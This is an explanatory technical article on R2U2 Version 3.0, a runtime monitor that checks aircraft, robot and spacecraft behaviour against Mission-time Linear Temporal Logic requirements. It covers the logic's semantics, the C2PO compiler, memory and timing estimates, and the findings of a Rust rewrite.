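# R2U2 Version 3.0: Kristin Yvonne Rozier's runtime monitoring toolchain and its use on aircraft, robots and spacecraft

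## What R2U2 does and the logic it checks

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is an open-source monitor for aircraft, robots and spacecraft. It reads sensor and software values from a running machine and reports, for every time step, whether the machine meets its requirements. Engineers write these requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Kristin Yvonne Rozier, an aerospace engineer and computer scientist, leads the group at Iowa State University that develops R2U2. The group presented Version 3.0 in 2023 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. The monitor comes as software and as a circuit design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

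### Checking a machine while it runs

Runtime verification means checking a system's actual behaviour against a formal requirement, either while the system runs or afterwards from its logs. Model checking, by contrast, is a design-time method that searches all the behaviours a design allows. Rozier and Schumann (2017) argue in *R2U2*, an overview of the tool at that time, that exhaustive checking is out of reach for some parts of today's mixed software and hardware systems, so some of the checking has to happen during operation. A runtime monitor examines only the run it observes and proves nothing about other runs, but it checks the real vehicle, including its sensors and battery.

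One flight rule for a drone requires it to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. Nobody can prove at the design stage that the drone will do this in every wind. A monitor that receives the command and the altitude at each step can determine within 40 seconds of each takeoff command whether the drone followed the rule, and other onboard software can act on the result.

Memory and computing time are scarce on flight systems, and the flight software usually uses most of both. If the monitor sometimes runs too long, it can delay the control loop it should protect. Changes to safety-critical code or hardware can endanger a vehicle's flight certification. A false alarm may do as much harm as a missed fault, for instance by aborting a mission that was going well. So the monitor has to be small, its time and memory use have to be calculable before flight, and the system it watches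 has to behave as if the monitor were absent.

The name summarizes these demands, which Rozier and Schumann trace to the US Federal Aviation Administration, NASA and other regulators. "Realizable" means that the language can express engineers' actual requirements, the monitor can run on different platforms, and engineers can load new requirements between mission stages without rebuilding the monitor. "Responsive" means that the monitor works in real time and reports whether a requirement is satisfied or violated as soon as the inputs determine the answer, within a delay known in advance. "Unobtrusive" means that the monitor does not affect the vehicle's behaviour, timing or certification, and stays within its limits on size, weight, power and bandwidth.

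What counts as unobtrusive depends on the vehicle. NASA's Swift drone already had its flight certification, so R2U2 could only read from the system bus, the shared line on which components exchange data. On NASA's Autonomy Operating System, a software platform for drones, it could publish messages there too. In neither case did the monitor need extra code inside the programs it watched, which lets it cover closed-source components as long as they publish some record of what they do. (The README of R2U2 expands the second R as "Reconfigurable", while the description on the same repository keeps "Responsive".)

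### A logic with deadlines

R2U2's language derives from linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its smallest pieces are atoms, statements that are true or false at a single step, such as "altitude is at least 600 feet". A trace is the sequence of steps, each with the atoms that hold there. LTL joins atoms with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" that apply across steps. These operators constrain the order of observations but not the time between them, as *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) points out. Chaining LTL's "next step" operator can express a deadline, but a limit of 40 seconds at 100 steps a second would require 4,000 of them.

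If the requirement "every request is eventually granted" has no deadline, a monitor can never report it false while the system runs, because the grant may still arrive. Similarly, the monitor can never report that an "always" requirement without a time bound is true.

Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic (MLTL) fixes this by giving each temporal operator a closed interval of whole time steps. R2U2's *Quick-Start Guide* gives the request example as `request -> F[0,5] grant`, which means that if a request occurs, a grant must occur within five steps. The monitor can therefore reach a verdict after five steps at most. A step may be a clock tick, a second or any other unit that suits the platform. The tradeoff is that MLTL cannot express requirements with no time limit. Where an engineer names no duration, the interval is the length of the mission, which for a small drone may be the half hour its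 battery lasts.

The full syntax of an MLTL formula φ is short:

`φ ::= true | false | p | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ξ | ψ ∨ ξ | G[a,b] ψ | F[a,b] ψ | ψ U[a,b] ξ | ψ R[a,b] ξ`

Here p is an atom, ψ and ξ are smaller formulas, and a and b are whole numbers with 0 ≤ a ≤ b. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, define the temporal operators as follows for a formula evaluated at step i, provided the trace is long enough to reach the interval:

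| Formula | Name | Holds at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| `G[a,b] ψ` | globally | ψ holds at every step from i+a to i+b |
| `F[a,b] ψ` | eventually | ψ holds at one or more steps from i+a to i+b |
| `ψ U[a,b] ξ` | until | ξ holds at some step j from i+a to i+b, and ψ holds at every step from i+a to j−1 |
| `ψ R[a,b] ξ` | release | ξ holds at every step from i+a to i+b, except that a step may fail if ψ held at an earlier step of the interval |

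`F[a,b] ψ` ("eventually") means the same as `true U[a,b] ψ`, and `G[a,b] ψ` ("globally") means the same as `false R[a,b] ψ`. MLTL has no "next" operator because `G[1,1] ψ` expresses the same thing.

The "until" formula `p U[3,7] q` requires p to hold only inside the interval, so the value of p at steps 0, 1 and 2 is irrelevant. Metric temporal logic, the older and broader logic of timed operators from which MLTL derives, requires p from the present step onward. An MLTL user who wants that must write `G[0,2] p ∧ (p U[3,7] q)`. Sometimes a simpler operator can replace "until". Rozier and Schumann give a battery rule in which the current may exceed 50 amperes only briefly, `(I > 50) U[0,29] (I ≤ 50)` with steps of one second. The left side is the negation of the right, so `F[0,29] (I ≤ 50)` would be enough.

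"Release" suits duties that a later event cancels. In another of their rules, a drone must keep crossing from one sector of airspace to the next at least once a minute unless it receives a command to loiter. If no command comes, the duty lasts for the whole interval.

The published definitions of "release" differ. In the paper by Aurandt and her co-authors, ξ may be false at a step only if ψ was true at an earlier step. In *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic*, the R2U2 documentation page on the semantics the tool implements, it is enough for ψ to be true at the same step. If ψ is true and ξ is false at the first step of the interval, the formula is therefore false under the paper's definition but true under the documentation's. The paper's definition is the safer guide because only it preserves the standard equivalence between `¬(ψ U ξ)` and `¬ψ R ¬ξ`, which the paper's rule for evaluating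 "release" early depends on. Slips like this are one reason to put the logic into a form that a computer can check, as Wang, Sloan and Kosaian (2025) did with a proof assistant in *Formalizing MLTL in Isabelle/HOL*.

Past-time MLTL has corresponding operators, H ("historically"), O ("once"), S ("since") and T ("trigger"), whose intervals count steps into the past. At step 6, `H[2,5] ψ` requires ψ at every step from 1 to 4, and `O[2,5] ψ` requires it at one or more of them. `ψ S[a,b] ξ` holds when ξ held at some step of the window and ψ has held at every later step of the window. "Trigger" relates to "since" as "release" does to "until". The verdict on a past-time formula over plain atoms is available immediately because every input it needs has already arrived.

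Version 3.0 did not yet use past-time MLTL. Aurandt and colleagues report that its past-time monitoring still followed a hardware design for past-time metric temporal logic from *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems* (Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer, 2013). In that design, "p since q" requires p to hold up to the present step. For example, at step 10 the window for `p S[2,5] q` runs from step 5 to step 8. If q held at step 6, and p held at steps 7 and 8 but not at step 9, the older definition gives false and past-time MLTL gives true. Because of this difference, "since" formulas moved from Version 3.0 to the newer Rust monitor should be checked for such cases.

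### How the verdicts come out

A specification is a requirement written as a formula, and a verdict is the monitor's answer, true or false, for a given step. R2U2's documentation page *Runtime Monitoring* describes the output as a stream of time and verdict pairs that covers every step of the run. The verdict for a step often arrives after that step because a future-time formula may depend on later inputs.

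The formula `G[0,2] p` means that p holds now and for the next two steps. In this example, p is true at steps 0, 1, 2 and 4, and false at step 3.

| Step | p | What the input settles | Output line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | nothing | none |
| 1 | true | nothing | none |
| 2 | true | step 0 is true | `0:0,T` |
| 3 | false | steps 1, 2 and 3 are false | `0:3,F` |
| 4 | true | nothing | none |

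By step 2, p has held at steps 0, 1 and 2, so the monitor can give a verdict of true for step 0. The false input at step 3 falls within the windows that begin at steps 1, 2 and 3, so the monitor can immediately give a verdict of false for all three. The verdict for step 4 stays open until p turns false or step 6 arrives.

The output line for the failures reads `0:3,F`. The 0 is the formula's number, counted from zero in the order of the specification file, the 3 is a time step, and F means false. When one input settles several consecutive equal verdicts, R2U2 prints only the last step, and that line covers every step since the previous line for that formula. Here, `0:3,F` reports failures at steps 1, 2 and 3. Equal verdicts that the monitor reaches at different moments still get separate lines. If p had stayed true at step 3, the next line would have been `0:1,T`.

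The observer, the set of instructions and memory that evaluates one specification, can do this without storing every input. In the algorithm for "globally" by Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, it stores the latest input and the step at which the current run of true inputs began. When a true input arrives at step t, it checks whether the run is long enough to fill the interval and, if so, writes "true" for step t−b. When a false input arrives, it writes "false" for step t−a. With a = 0 and b = 2, this yields the two lines above.

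Step 4 also shows how a finished recording differs from a live stream. By the documentation's definitions, a trace that ended after step 4 would satisfy the formula there, since nothing left in it contradicts p. R2U2 gives no verdict for that step because stream-based monitors always treat the trace as continuing, an assumption Aurandt and her co-authors state in a footnote.

Many other monitors evaluate temporal logic, while tools such as RTLola and TeSSLa use their own specification languages, which are arguably more expressive but take longer to learn. In *R2U2 Playground*, R2U2's developers Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) compare it with nine other temporal-logic monitors and say that only R2U2 can run on board and give real-time verdicts for both future-time and past-time properties.

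### From a NASA prototype to Version 3.0

R2U2 began in 2013 as a collaboration at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where Rozier then worked. Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann (2014), in *Temporal-Logic Based Runtime Observer Pairs for System Health Management of Real-Time Systems*, gave each future-time formula two observers. One reports a verdict as soon as the inputs allow. The other reports true, false or "maybe" at every step, which also confirms that the monitor is still running. By 2017 the framework combined these observers with sensor filters and with Bayesian networks, which use several verdicts together to estimate the most likely fault. In their overview that year, Rozier and Schumann said that the implementations were research prototypes, not freely available, and that nobody had extensively validated that they matched the proved algorithms in every configuration. In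 2020 Kempa and colleagues redesigned the future-time observers around a more efficient kind of queue, after even the smallest configuration of the old design had failed to fit into the spare space on a chip in NASA's robot Robonaut2.

Version 3.0 followed in 2023 and focused largely on usability. The older specification language came from the hardware engine and kept its restrictions. It offered the basic MLTL operators but allowed only one operator in an expression over numbers, so a single expression could not add two readings and compare the sum with a limit. Engineers who did not know the architecture struggled to write specifications that colleagues could read and confirm. Version 3.0 replaced the language and added a compiler, C2PO, for the new one.

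Users also had trouble predicting how much memory and time a formula would need. Two formulas with the same meaning can need different amounts, and users can't tell which needs more just by reading them. For instance, the engine at that time built "or" out of "not" and "and". Aurandt and colleagues counted four instructions for a single "or" and one for an "and". Version 3.0 therefore came with a web application that estimates a specification's time and memory use while the user is still editing it.

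The remaining aim concerned flight certification. Ordinary programs allocate memory as they run, which can be slow, fragment the memory or fail. Many mission-critical systems forbid this or cannot support it. The C monitor in Version 3.0 reserves all its memory in advance, within limits that engineers set when they install it, so they know before launch the most memory it will use.

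## Writing specifications and compiling them

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly and still mislead its users if the formula states the wrong requirement. Such mistakes are rarely obvious, and a bad formula can produce plausible verdicts for a whole flight. Rozier argued in 2016 that specification, the work of turning requirements into formulas, is the biggest bottleneck in formal methods and autonomy. The formulas must be correct and together cover everything the system must do, and engineers must be able to explain each verdict.

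Version 3.0 introduced C2PO (Configuration Compiler for Property Organization), which R2U2's developers designed after consulting outside groups that used the monitor on real systems. C2PO compiles a text file of specifications into a configuration, the set of observers that the monitor loads. Users can therefore correct a formula without changing code that has already passed certification.

### The C2PO language

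The notation before C2PO used numbers for both signals and intermediate results. In that style, the rule that two altimeters must agree now and for the next five steps looks like this:

```
a0 := int(s0) == s1;
G[0,5] a0;
```

A reader has to know that `s0` and `s1` are the altimeters and that `a0` stands for their agreement. In C2PO the same rule carries its own names:

```
INPUT
    alt_left, alt_right: int;
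FTSPEC
    G[0,5] (alt_left == alt_right);
```

The new language follows the style of SMV, the input language of a model checker. R2U2's *Input Language*, the official guide, describes five kinds of section. `INPUT` declares the signals and their types, `STRUCT` groups related values under one name, and `DEFINE` names expressions. `FTSPEC` contains future-time formulas, and `PTSPEC` contains past-time formulas. Sections can appear more than once, but the file must declare each name before using it. A separate mapping gives the compiler the position of each named signal in the input data, so people can write formulas without knowing how the signals will reach the monitor.

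The basic types are `bool`, `int` and `float`, along with arrays and structs built from them. For the software monitors, engineers choose the C type behind `int` and `float`, for example a 16-bit unsigned integer. For the FPGA they choose a width in bits. Expressions over numbers can now combine several operators:

```
INPUT
    takeoff: bool;
    main_amps, backup_amps: float;
DEFINE
    total := main_amps + backup_amps;
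FTSPEC
    surge: takeoff -> F[0,10] (total < 50.0);
```

This specification requires the combined current to be below 50 amperes at some point within ten steps of a takeoff command. The compiler replaces `total` with its definition wherever it occurs. Other specifications can refer to this one by its label, `surge`, which the monitor can also print in place of the formula's number.

Some restrictions prevent errors during flight. The divisor in a division must be a constant, so the monitor can never divide by a sensor reading that happens to be zero. An exponent must also be constant, and an array index must be a plain numeral. Equality between two floats depends on a tolerance that engineers set when they build the monitor. (The guide prints that inequality the wrong way round: floats should count as equal when they differ by less than the tolerance, not by more.)

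Many real requirements apply one rule to every sensor of a kind. Copying the formula by hand for each sensor makes the file long and invites mistakes, such as a copy that still refers to the previous sensor. C2PO's set aggregation operators avoid the copying. With an array `temp` of four temperature readings, an engineer can write:

`foreach(t: temp)((t > 90.0) -> F[0,10] (t < 80.0))`

Each sensor that reads above 90 degrees must then read below 80 at some point within ten steps. During compilation, C2PO expands the line into four formulas joined by "and". The operator `forsome` works the same way with "or". Because the monitor evaluates the expanded version, `foreach` over a hundred sensors needs about as many resources as a hundred handwritten copies. The monitor also returns a single verdict for the whole set, so a false verdict does not identify the hot sensor. An engineer who needs to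 know which one has to write separate specifications. Version 3.0 also introduced counting operators, such as "at most n of these", in its C monitor, but the current guide lists `forexactly`, `foratleast` and `foratmost` only as words reserved for future use.

Temporal operators work on true and false values, so numeric sensor readings must first be converted. In Version 3.0, two modules could do this. The older one, the atomic checker, applies a filter to a signal and compares the result with a constant or another signal. Its filters include a rate of change, a moving average and the difference between two angles, which matters for compass headings because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only two degrees apart. The newer module, the Booleanizer, evaluates arbitrary arithmetic, bitwise operations and comparisons. It breaks an expression into instructions with one operation each, so `main_amps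 + backup_amps < 50.0` becomes an addition followed by a comparison of the stored sum with 50.

In Version 3.0, only the C monitor had the Booleanizer; the C++ monitor and the FPGA design did not. The command-line tool for the newer Rust monitor enables it by default, according to R2U2's documentation. If all the inputs are already true or false, engineers can switch it off to save resources. Version 3.0 let the modules feed one another in any order, so a numerical check could take the result of a temporal formula as input without adding a step of delay.

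### Contracts and the inactive case

Many aerospace requirements have the form "whenever condition p holds, property q must hold". Such a requirement is an assume-guarantee contract, in which p is the assumption and q is the guarantee. The obvious translation is the logical implication `p -> q`, but this is true whenever p is false.

The drone's takeoff rule, `takeoff -> F[0,40] (altitude >= 600)`, is true whenever `takeoff` is false. A test flight log with only true verdicts could therefore mean that the drone climbed correctly after every command, that no command came, or that somebody connected the `takeoff` input to the wrong signal and it stayed false throughout. In the last two cases, the flight did not test the requirement.

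C2PO therefore has a separate arrow, `=>`, for contracts:

| Assumption p | Guarantee q | `p -> q` | `p => q` |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true or false | true | inactive |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |

The monitor prints the three outcomes as `inactive`, `verified` and `invalid`. In the drone example, a log with only `inactive` results would mean that the test had not exercised the rule. NASA's Lunar Gateway team, among others, structures its requirements as contracts.

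A contract needs a label and must be the outermost operator of its specification. The C monitor must also be compiled with an option for this extra output. Without that option, for example in a monitor stripped down for flight, R2U2 treats the requirement as an ordinary implication and its logs don't distinguish the inactive case.

### From formula to instructions

The formula `G[1,2] (s0 || s1)`, which Aurandt and colleagues use as an example in the Playground paper, requires at least one of two inputs to be true at each of the next two steps. C2PO first parses the formula into a syntax tree with one node for each operator and operand. `G` ("globally") is at the top, `||` ("or") is below it, and the two inputs are at the bottom.

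The compiler then checks types. The operator `||` takes two Boolean values and returns one, and `G` takes an interval and a Boolean value. If the file declared `s0` as an integer, the compiler would reject the formula, and the author would have to write a comparison such as `s0 > 0`.

C2PO then transforms the tree in a series of passes, in the order given by R2U2's developer page *Internal Architecture*. The compiler expands set aggregation and replaces references to structs and arrays with the data they stand for. It then applies rewrite rules, which replace an expression with an equivalent one that uses fewer resources, and converts operators that the chosen monitor does not support, so that `s0 || s1` may become `!(!s0 && !s1)`. The last passes merge duplicate parts of the tree, check satisfiability if the user requests it, and calculate how much storage each node needs.

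Finally, C2PO walks through the tree from the bottom up and writes one instruction per node. For a monitor that has an "or" instruction, the result amounts to this:

```
n0: read s0
n1: read s1
n2: n0 or n1
n3: globally [1,2] of n2
n4: output n3 as specification 0
```

At each time step the monitor runs through this list. Suppose neither input is true at step 0, one is true at steps 1 and 2, and neither is true at step 3. After step 2, the "or" has held at both steps in the window for step 0, so the monitor prints `0:0,T`. The "or" fails at step 3, which is in the windows for steps 1 and 2, so the monitor prints `0:2,F`, which covers both.

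R2U2 interprets a list of instructions, so a new configuration can be loaded as data without changing the program or circuit that executes it. Some other monitors translate each formula into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads inputs. A 2018 taxonomy of monitoring tools described R2U2 that way, and R2U2's developers have since corrected the description.

A drawback of this rewriting is that the monitor no longer runs exactly the formula the engineer wrote. C2PO can therefore output the compiled specification as text, which R2U2's *Output Formats* recommends for validation and debugging. One of the formats puts each operator before its operands, which makes the grouping explicit. For example, it shows whether the compiler applied `G` in `G[0,3] q && r` to `q` alone or to `q && r`.

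### Smaller configurations

Specifications for one vehicle often share expressions. For example, several rules may depend on whether the navigation system has a reliable position. Common subexpression elimination keeps one copy of each identical subtree, and every formula that needs it reads the same result. If the example above had a second specification, `F[0,3] (s0 || s1)`, that specification could reuse instruction `n2` and would need only its own "eventually" and output instructions.

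Kempa and colleagues tested this on randomly generated MLTL formulas, where it made monitoring 37% faster and reduced memory use by 4.3%. The memory saving is small, and a shared node must still keep each result until its slowest reader has used it. R2U2's developers expect larger savings on specifications written by people, because these repeat patterns more often than random formulas do. That is plausible, but the test covered only random formulas. The optimization is on by default.

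Some formulas contain no duplicates but still use more operators than they need. For example, `G[0,4] G[2,6] p && G[2,10] q` has four operators. The two nested "globally" operators together cover steps 2 to 10, so they can merge into `G[2,10] p`. Both sides of the "and" then have the same interval, so the formula shrinks to `G[2,10] (p && q)`, which has two operators.

An ordinary rewriting pass may miss the second improvement. If it examines the "and" before merging the nested operators, the two sides do not match yet, and a single pass does not return to the "and" after the merge. More generally, the order of the rules affects the result because each rewrite replaces the old form, so an early choice can rule out a better result.

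Equality saturation avoids this by keeping the old forms. It stores expressions in a graph whose nodes are groups of equivalent expressions. After the first rule fires, `G[0,4] G[2,6] p` and `G[2,10] p` belong to the same group. The "and" refers to that group rather than to either form, so the second rule can now match. The compiler applies rules until none adds anything new, then picks the version of the whole formula that needs the fewest resources to monitor.

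C2PO does this with egglog, an existing engine for such graphs. According to R2U2's documentation, the result is the smallest encoding that the predefined rewrite rules can reach, so a shorter equivalent may exist that no rule leads to. The feature currently handles each formula separately, but the developers plan to extend it to whole sets. Handling sets matters because the best form of one formula may share less with the others than a slightly longer form would.

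The search for equivalent forms makes compilation slower. The number of forms can grow exponentially, and a large formula may exhaust memory or time before the search finishes. Compilation happens on the ground, so the search adds no load to the vehicle's computer. Users have to install egglog and turn the feature on themselves. Johannsen and Rozier presented this approach in *Shrinking Mission-time LTL Runtime Monitors with Equality Saturation* at FMCAD, a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design, in September 2026.

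### Finding contradictions

A specification is satisfiable if at least one possible trace makes it true. `G[0,5] p && F[2,3] !p` is unsatisfiable because it requires p to be true at every step from 0 to 5 and false at step 2 or 3. A monitor would report a failure at every step, whatever the vehicle did. Such a contradiction is hard to see in a long formula with many intervals.

C2PO can check whether a formula is satisfiable by using Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints, or another solver that accepts the same input format. The check is off by default and can be slow. Satisfiability for MLTL is NEXPTIME-complete, so any checker will take impractically long on some formulas. The problem is somewhat easier (PSPACE-complete) if all intervals start at 0. In experiments with four translations of the problem for existing tools, the one for Z3 scaled best. *Scalable MLTL Runtime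 Monitoring and Satisfiability via Bit-Vector Encoding* (Johannsen, Jones and colleagues, 2025) encodes both monitoring and satisfiability checking in bit vectors, which are rows of bits that a processor can handle together.

The compiler checks each specification separately, so a file that contains both `G[0,5] p` and `F[0,5] !p` passes, although no run can satisfy both at the same step. To find such conflicts, an engineer can join the specifications with "and" and check the combined formula. They can also check a formula's negation. If the negation is unsatisfiable, the original is true on every trace, and monitoring it can never reveal a violation.

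### The Playground and FRET

The Playground, which appeared in 2025, lets engineers try a specification in a web browser without installing anything. They enter a C2PO file and a table of input values, then step through the trace forwards or backwards. The page highlights the current row of the table, prints each verdict when the monitor reaches it and draws the verdicts on a timeline. With `G[1,2] (s0 || s1)`, a user can see the verdict for step 0 appear only at step 2.

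Another view shows the syntax tree, with temporal operators in red and Booleanizer nodes in grey. Users can turn the compiler's options on and off and watch the tree change. In an example with six specifications, turning off the Booleanizer removes the grey nodes, and preventing the formulas from sharing subexpressions adds red nodes.

The Playground runs the real Rust monitor on its server, so its verdicts don't depend on a separate simulation that might behave differently. Users can export the configuration for a finished specification as a binary file or as an array to paste into C or Rust code. Users at NASA asked for longer traces, so the developers added a marker that lets one row stand for many steps. A row that begins with `@99` applies to every step since the previous row, up to and including step 99.

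Aurandt and colleagues report that sharing the Playground with Collins Aerospace, Kansas State University and NASA made R2U2 easier to adopt. They also taught with it at a 2025 summer school and at Iowa State. These are the developers' own observations, not a controlled comparison, so they don't show how many specification errors the tool prevents.

Playground users still have to write temporal logic. With NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), they can start from structured English. A sentence in FRET's language, FRETish, has five fields: scope, condition, component, timing and response. The request rule from R2U2's *Quick-Start Guide* could be written as "when request, the arbiter shall within 5 ticks satisfy grant". FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic and explains their formal meaning to the author. According to NASA's presentation of the tool, it also checks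 whether a set of requirements is consistent. This covers conflicts between specifications, which C2PO doesn't detect because it checks each specification separately.

The direct link from FRET to R2U2 dates from June 2026 and lets engineers start from a sentence that colleagues without training in logic can read and review. Before then, FRET connected to another runtime monitor, Copilot, through a tool called Ogma. A NASA team had also used FRET alongside Copilot and R2U2 in 2024 work on a system called Troupe.

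None of these tools can determine whether a formula captures what its author meant. The earlier formula `request -> F[0,5] grant` has the right types, is satisfiable, and sounds reasonable in English, but R2U2 evaluates it at every step. If the request signal stays on for 20 steps, a grant must occur within five steps of each one, although the author may have wanted one grant for the whole request. Two separate requests three steps apart can also be satisfied by the same grant. The formula even holds if an arbiter issues grants constantly, with or without requests.

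Stepping through a trace in the Playground would expose any of these cases, if the engineer thinks to try it. Someone who knows the system then has to decide whether the verdict is right for the arbiter's purpose.

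## Memory, timing and the correctness of the monitor

How much memory and time a configuration needs depends largely on how long the parts of its formulas have to wait for one another.

### Queues and delays

In the formula `p && G[0,5] q`, the value of p is available at once, but the "globally" operator, `G`, may need five more steps before it can give a verdict of true. The "and" can only combine verdicts for the same step, so R2U2 has to keep each value of p until the matching verdict from `G` is available.

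R2U2 keeps each node's verdicts in a shared connection queue, a circular buffer that one node writes and any number of parent nodes read. Each slot holds a verdict and a time step, and consecutive equal verdicts share a slot. If the queue holds "true up to step 3" and "false up to step 7", and a false verdict for step 8 arrives, R2U2 changes the 7 to an 8. Once the buffer is full, new verdicts overwrite the oldest ones, so the queue has to be long enough that no parent still needs a verdict when it is overwritten.

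The required length follows from the propagation delays. These are the least and greatest number of steps that can pass between the arrival of a step's inputs and the node's verdict for that step. Kempa and colleagues define them from the bottom of the syntax tree upwards:

| Node | Least delay | Greatest delay |
|---|---|---|
| input | 0 | 0 |
| `¬ψ` | least delay of ψ | greatest delay of ψ |
| `ψ ∧ ξ`, `ψ ∨ ξ` | smaller of the two least delays | larger of the two greatest delays |
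| `G[a,b] ψ`, `F[a,b] ψ` | least delay of ψ, plus a | greatest delay of ψ, plus b |
| `ψ U[a,b] ξ`, `ψ R[a,b] ξ` | smaller of the two least delays, plus a | larger of the two greatest delays, plus b |

A node's siblings are the other nodes that share a parent with it. The number of slots for a node g is then:

`slots(g) = max(greatest delay among g's siblings − least delay of g, 0) + 1`

The difference is the furthest that g can run ahead of its slowest sibling, and the extra slot holds the current verdict. For `p && G[0,5] q` the rule gives:

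| Node | Least delay | Greatest delay | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | 0 | 0 | (5 − 0) + 1 = 6 |
| `G[0,5] q` | 0 | 5 | (0 − 0) + 1 = 1 |
| `q` | 0 | 0 | 1 (no sibling) |
| `&&` | 0 | 5 | 1 (no sibling) |

The formula needs nine slots in all. If q stays true while p alternates between true and false, "globally" gives its verdict for step 0 at step 5, and by then the values of p for steps 0 to 5 fill six slots.

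Memory use therefore depends on the length of a step as well as on the formula. If the interval must cover five seconds and the system takes 100 steps a second, the interval becomes `[0,500]` and p alone needs 501 slots. R2U2's *C2PO Parse Tree* explains that the sizes apply to the formula after C2PO has rewritten it.

### Estimating resources before flight

Version 3.0's web application, the R2U2 Configuration Explorer, does this arithmetic, which would be tedious by hand for dozens of formulas. It shows the syntax tree, the effect of each compiler option, and separate estimates for software and for an FPGA.

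For software, the estimated worst-case time of a node g is the cost of the node itself plus the cost of everything below it:

`W_sw(g) = Cycles(g) + sum of W_sw(c) over all children c of g`

The `Cycles` table lists the number of processor clock cycles for each type of node. The default for "and" is 10, and users can enter their own values. The memory estimate is the total number of slots multiplied by the size of one slot. It leaves out instructions and pointers, but the queues usually take the most memory.

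The time figure is only an estimate because the real speed depends on the processor, the compiler version and the build environment. Even the length of the working directory's name can affect speed by shifting how data line up in the processor's cache. The formula also counts each node once, although a node may have several waiting verdicts to process in the same step.

The hardware estimate does account for waiting verdicts. Each type of node has an initial latency and an evaluation latency in microseconds. The tool multiplies the evaluation latency by the number of inputs that may be waiting, up to the size of the child's queue. In the example above, six values of p may be waiting at the "and" node.

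On an FPGA, the queues occupy block RAMs, which have a fixed size. A configuration that needs d slots of w bits each takes d / D(w) blocks, rounded up, where D(w) is the number of w-bit entries that fit in one block. Entries too wide for one block are spread over several. The tool also estimates the number of lookup tables, the small configurable elements that make up an FPGA's logic. Each operator needs a fixed number of comparators and adders or subtractors, and the number of lookup tables for these grows with w. R2U2's developers validated the approach on Virtex-5 and Zynq-7000 chips and on the ProASIC3L in Robonaut2.

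### Fixed memory and three separate monitors

The C monitor in Version 3.0 divides its preallocated memory into arenas, one for each kind of data, each with its own maximum size. When someone loads a configuration, R2U2 fills the arenas slot by slot until they are full. The slot estimate therefore helps in choosing the size of the queue arena before launch and in checking whether a later configuration will fit.

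A single header file also sets the bit widths and number types inside the monitor. For example, if a system frequently resets its specifications, its time values stay small, so engineers can store time steps in fewer bits and fit more queues into the same memory.

Version 3.0 had three monitors. The C version uses no dynamic memory and does not check array bounds, which makes it fast and predictable. The C++ version has both features, so it needs no tuning but has no fixed memory limit. The FPGA version, written in the hardware language VHDL, runs in parallel with the vehicle's processor and takes no computing time from it. The developers gave the three monitors different architectures so that one design fault would be less likely to affect them all. A vehicle could run all three and take a majority vote. The R2U2 repository now gives build instructions for the C monitor and the newer Rust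 monitor, but not for the C++ or FPGA versions.

### What the Rust rewrite found

The C monitor does not check array bounds, so a mistake in its code could make it read or overwrite memory outside an array. Aurandt and colleagues therefore translated it by hand into safe Rust, which prevents such errors. They left out Rust's standard library, which needs an operating system, so that the monitor can run directly on a microcontroller. As far as they knew, the only other runtime verification frameworks with Rust support, RTLola and TeSSLa, generated code that depends on that library.

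While translating, they wrote proofs for the algorithms and found several errors in the existing implementation. One group concerned the queues. In the 2020 design, a reader treated a queue as having nothing new whenever the read and write positions were equal. But in a circular buffer, they are equal both when the buffer is empty and when it has just filled up. In a queue with a single slot, the write position always returns to that slot, so a reader could never get a verdict out of it.

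Later releases fixed some of these errors, but Version 3.0 still needed "plus three" in the sizing rule instead of "plus one" to hide the rest. The four queues in the example each had two unnecessary slots, for a total of 17 instead of nine. The waste is small for a formula with an interval of 500 steps, but it can make up most of the queue memory in a configuration with many small nodes. The extra slots masked the fault, so users lost memory, and Aurandt and colleagues do not report wrong verdicts from it.

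The other finding affects timing. `ψ U[a,b] ξ` is true if ξ holds at the first step of the interval, whatever ψ does, and false if ξ never holds in the interval. The old "until" observer waited for both operands even when ξ alone could decide the result. Its loop, which Kempa and colleagues published in 2020, runs only while both input queues contain entries.

When q is true at step 0 and p is true throughout, the formula `(G[0,10] p) U[0,5] q` is true at step 0, and the monitor could report this immediately. The old observer waited until step 10, when the verdict of "globally" for step 0 became available. If both operands are plain inputs, they arrive together, so waiting for both adds no delay.

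When the group presented Version 3.0 in 2023, it stated that the observers provably report true and false verdicts at the first step with enough information. However, "until" could report verdicts later than that when its left side was slow. The verdicts were still correct and arrived within the greatest propagation delay, 15 steps in this example. A controller could safely rely on that limit, but one that counted on the earliest possible warning could receive it several steps late. The Rust monitor has a new "until" algorithm that gives these early verdicts, and "release" follows the same approach.

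### Fewer and smaller instructions

The Rust monitor also evaluates more operators directly. Version 3.0 had to build several of them from "not", "and" and "until", and each extra node needed its own instruction and queue.

| Formula | Instructions in Version 3.0 | Instructions in the Rust monitor |
|---|---|---|
| `ψ ∨ ξ` (or) | 4 | 1 |
| `ψ → ξ` (implies) | 3 | 2 |
| `ψ ↔ ξ` (equivalent) | 7 | 1 |
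| `ψ ⊕ ξ` (exactly one) | 8 | 2 |
| `ψ R[a,b] ξ` (release) | 4 | 1 |
| `ψ T[a,b] ξ` (trigger) | not available | 1 |

Aurandt and colleagues list six instructions for the old form of equivalence, but the formula they print has seven operators. "Not", "and", "until", "since" and "globally" still take one instruction each. "Globally" is now written as `false R[a,b] ψ`, so the monitor doesn't need separate code for it.

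The instructions shrank too. A temporal instruction went from 28 bytes to 16, and a Booleanizer instruction from 28 to 20. Part of the saving came from shortening the operation code, which had taken up four bytes. That is enough for over four billion operations, and the Booleanizer has only 40. An "or" that used to occupy 112 bytes of instruction memory now occupies 16.

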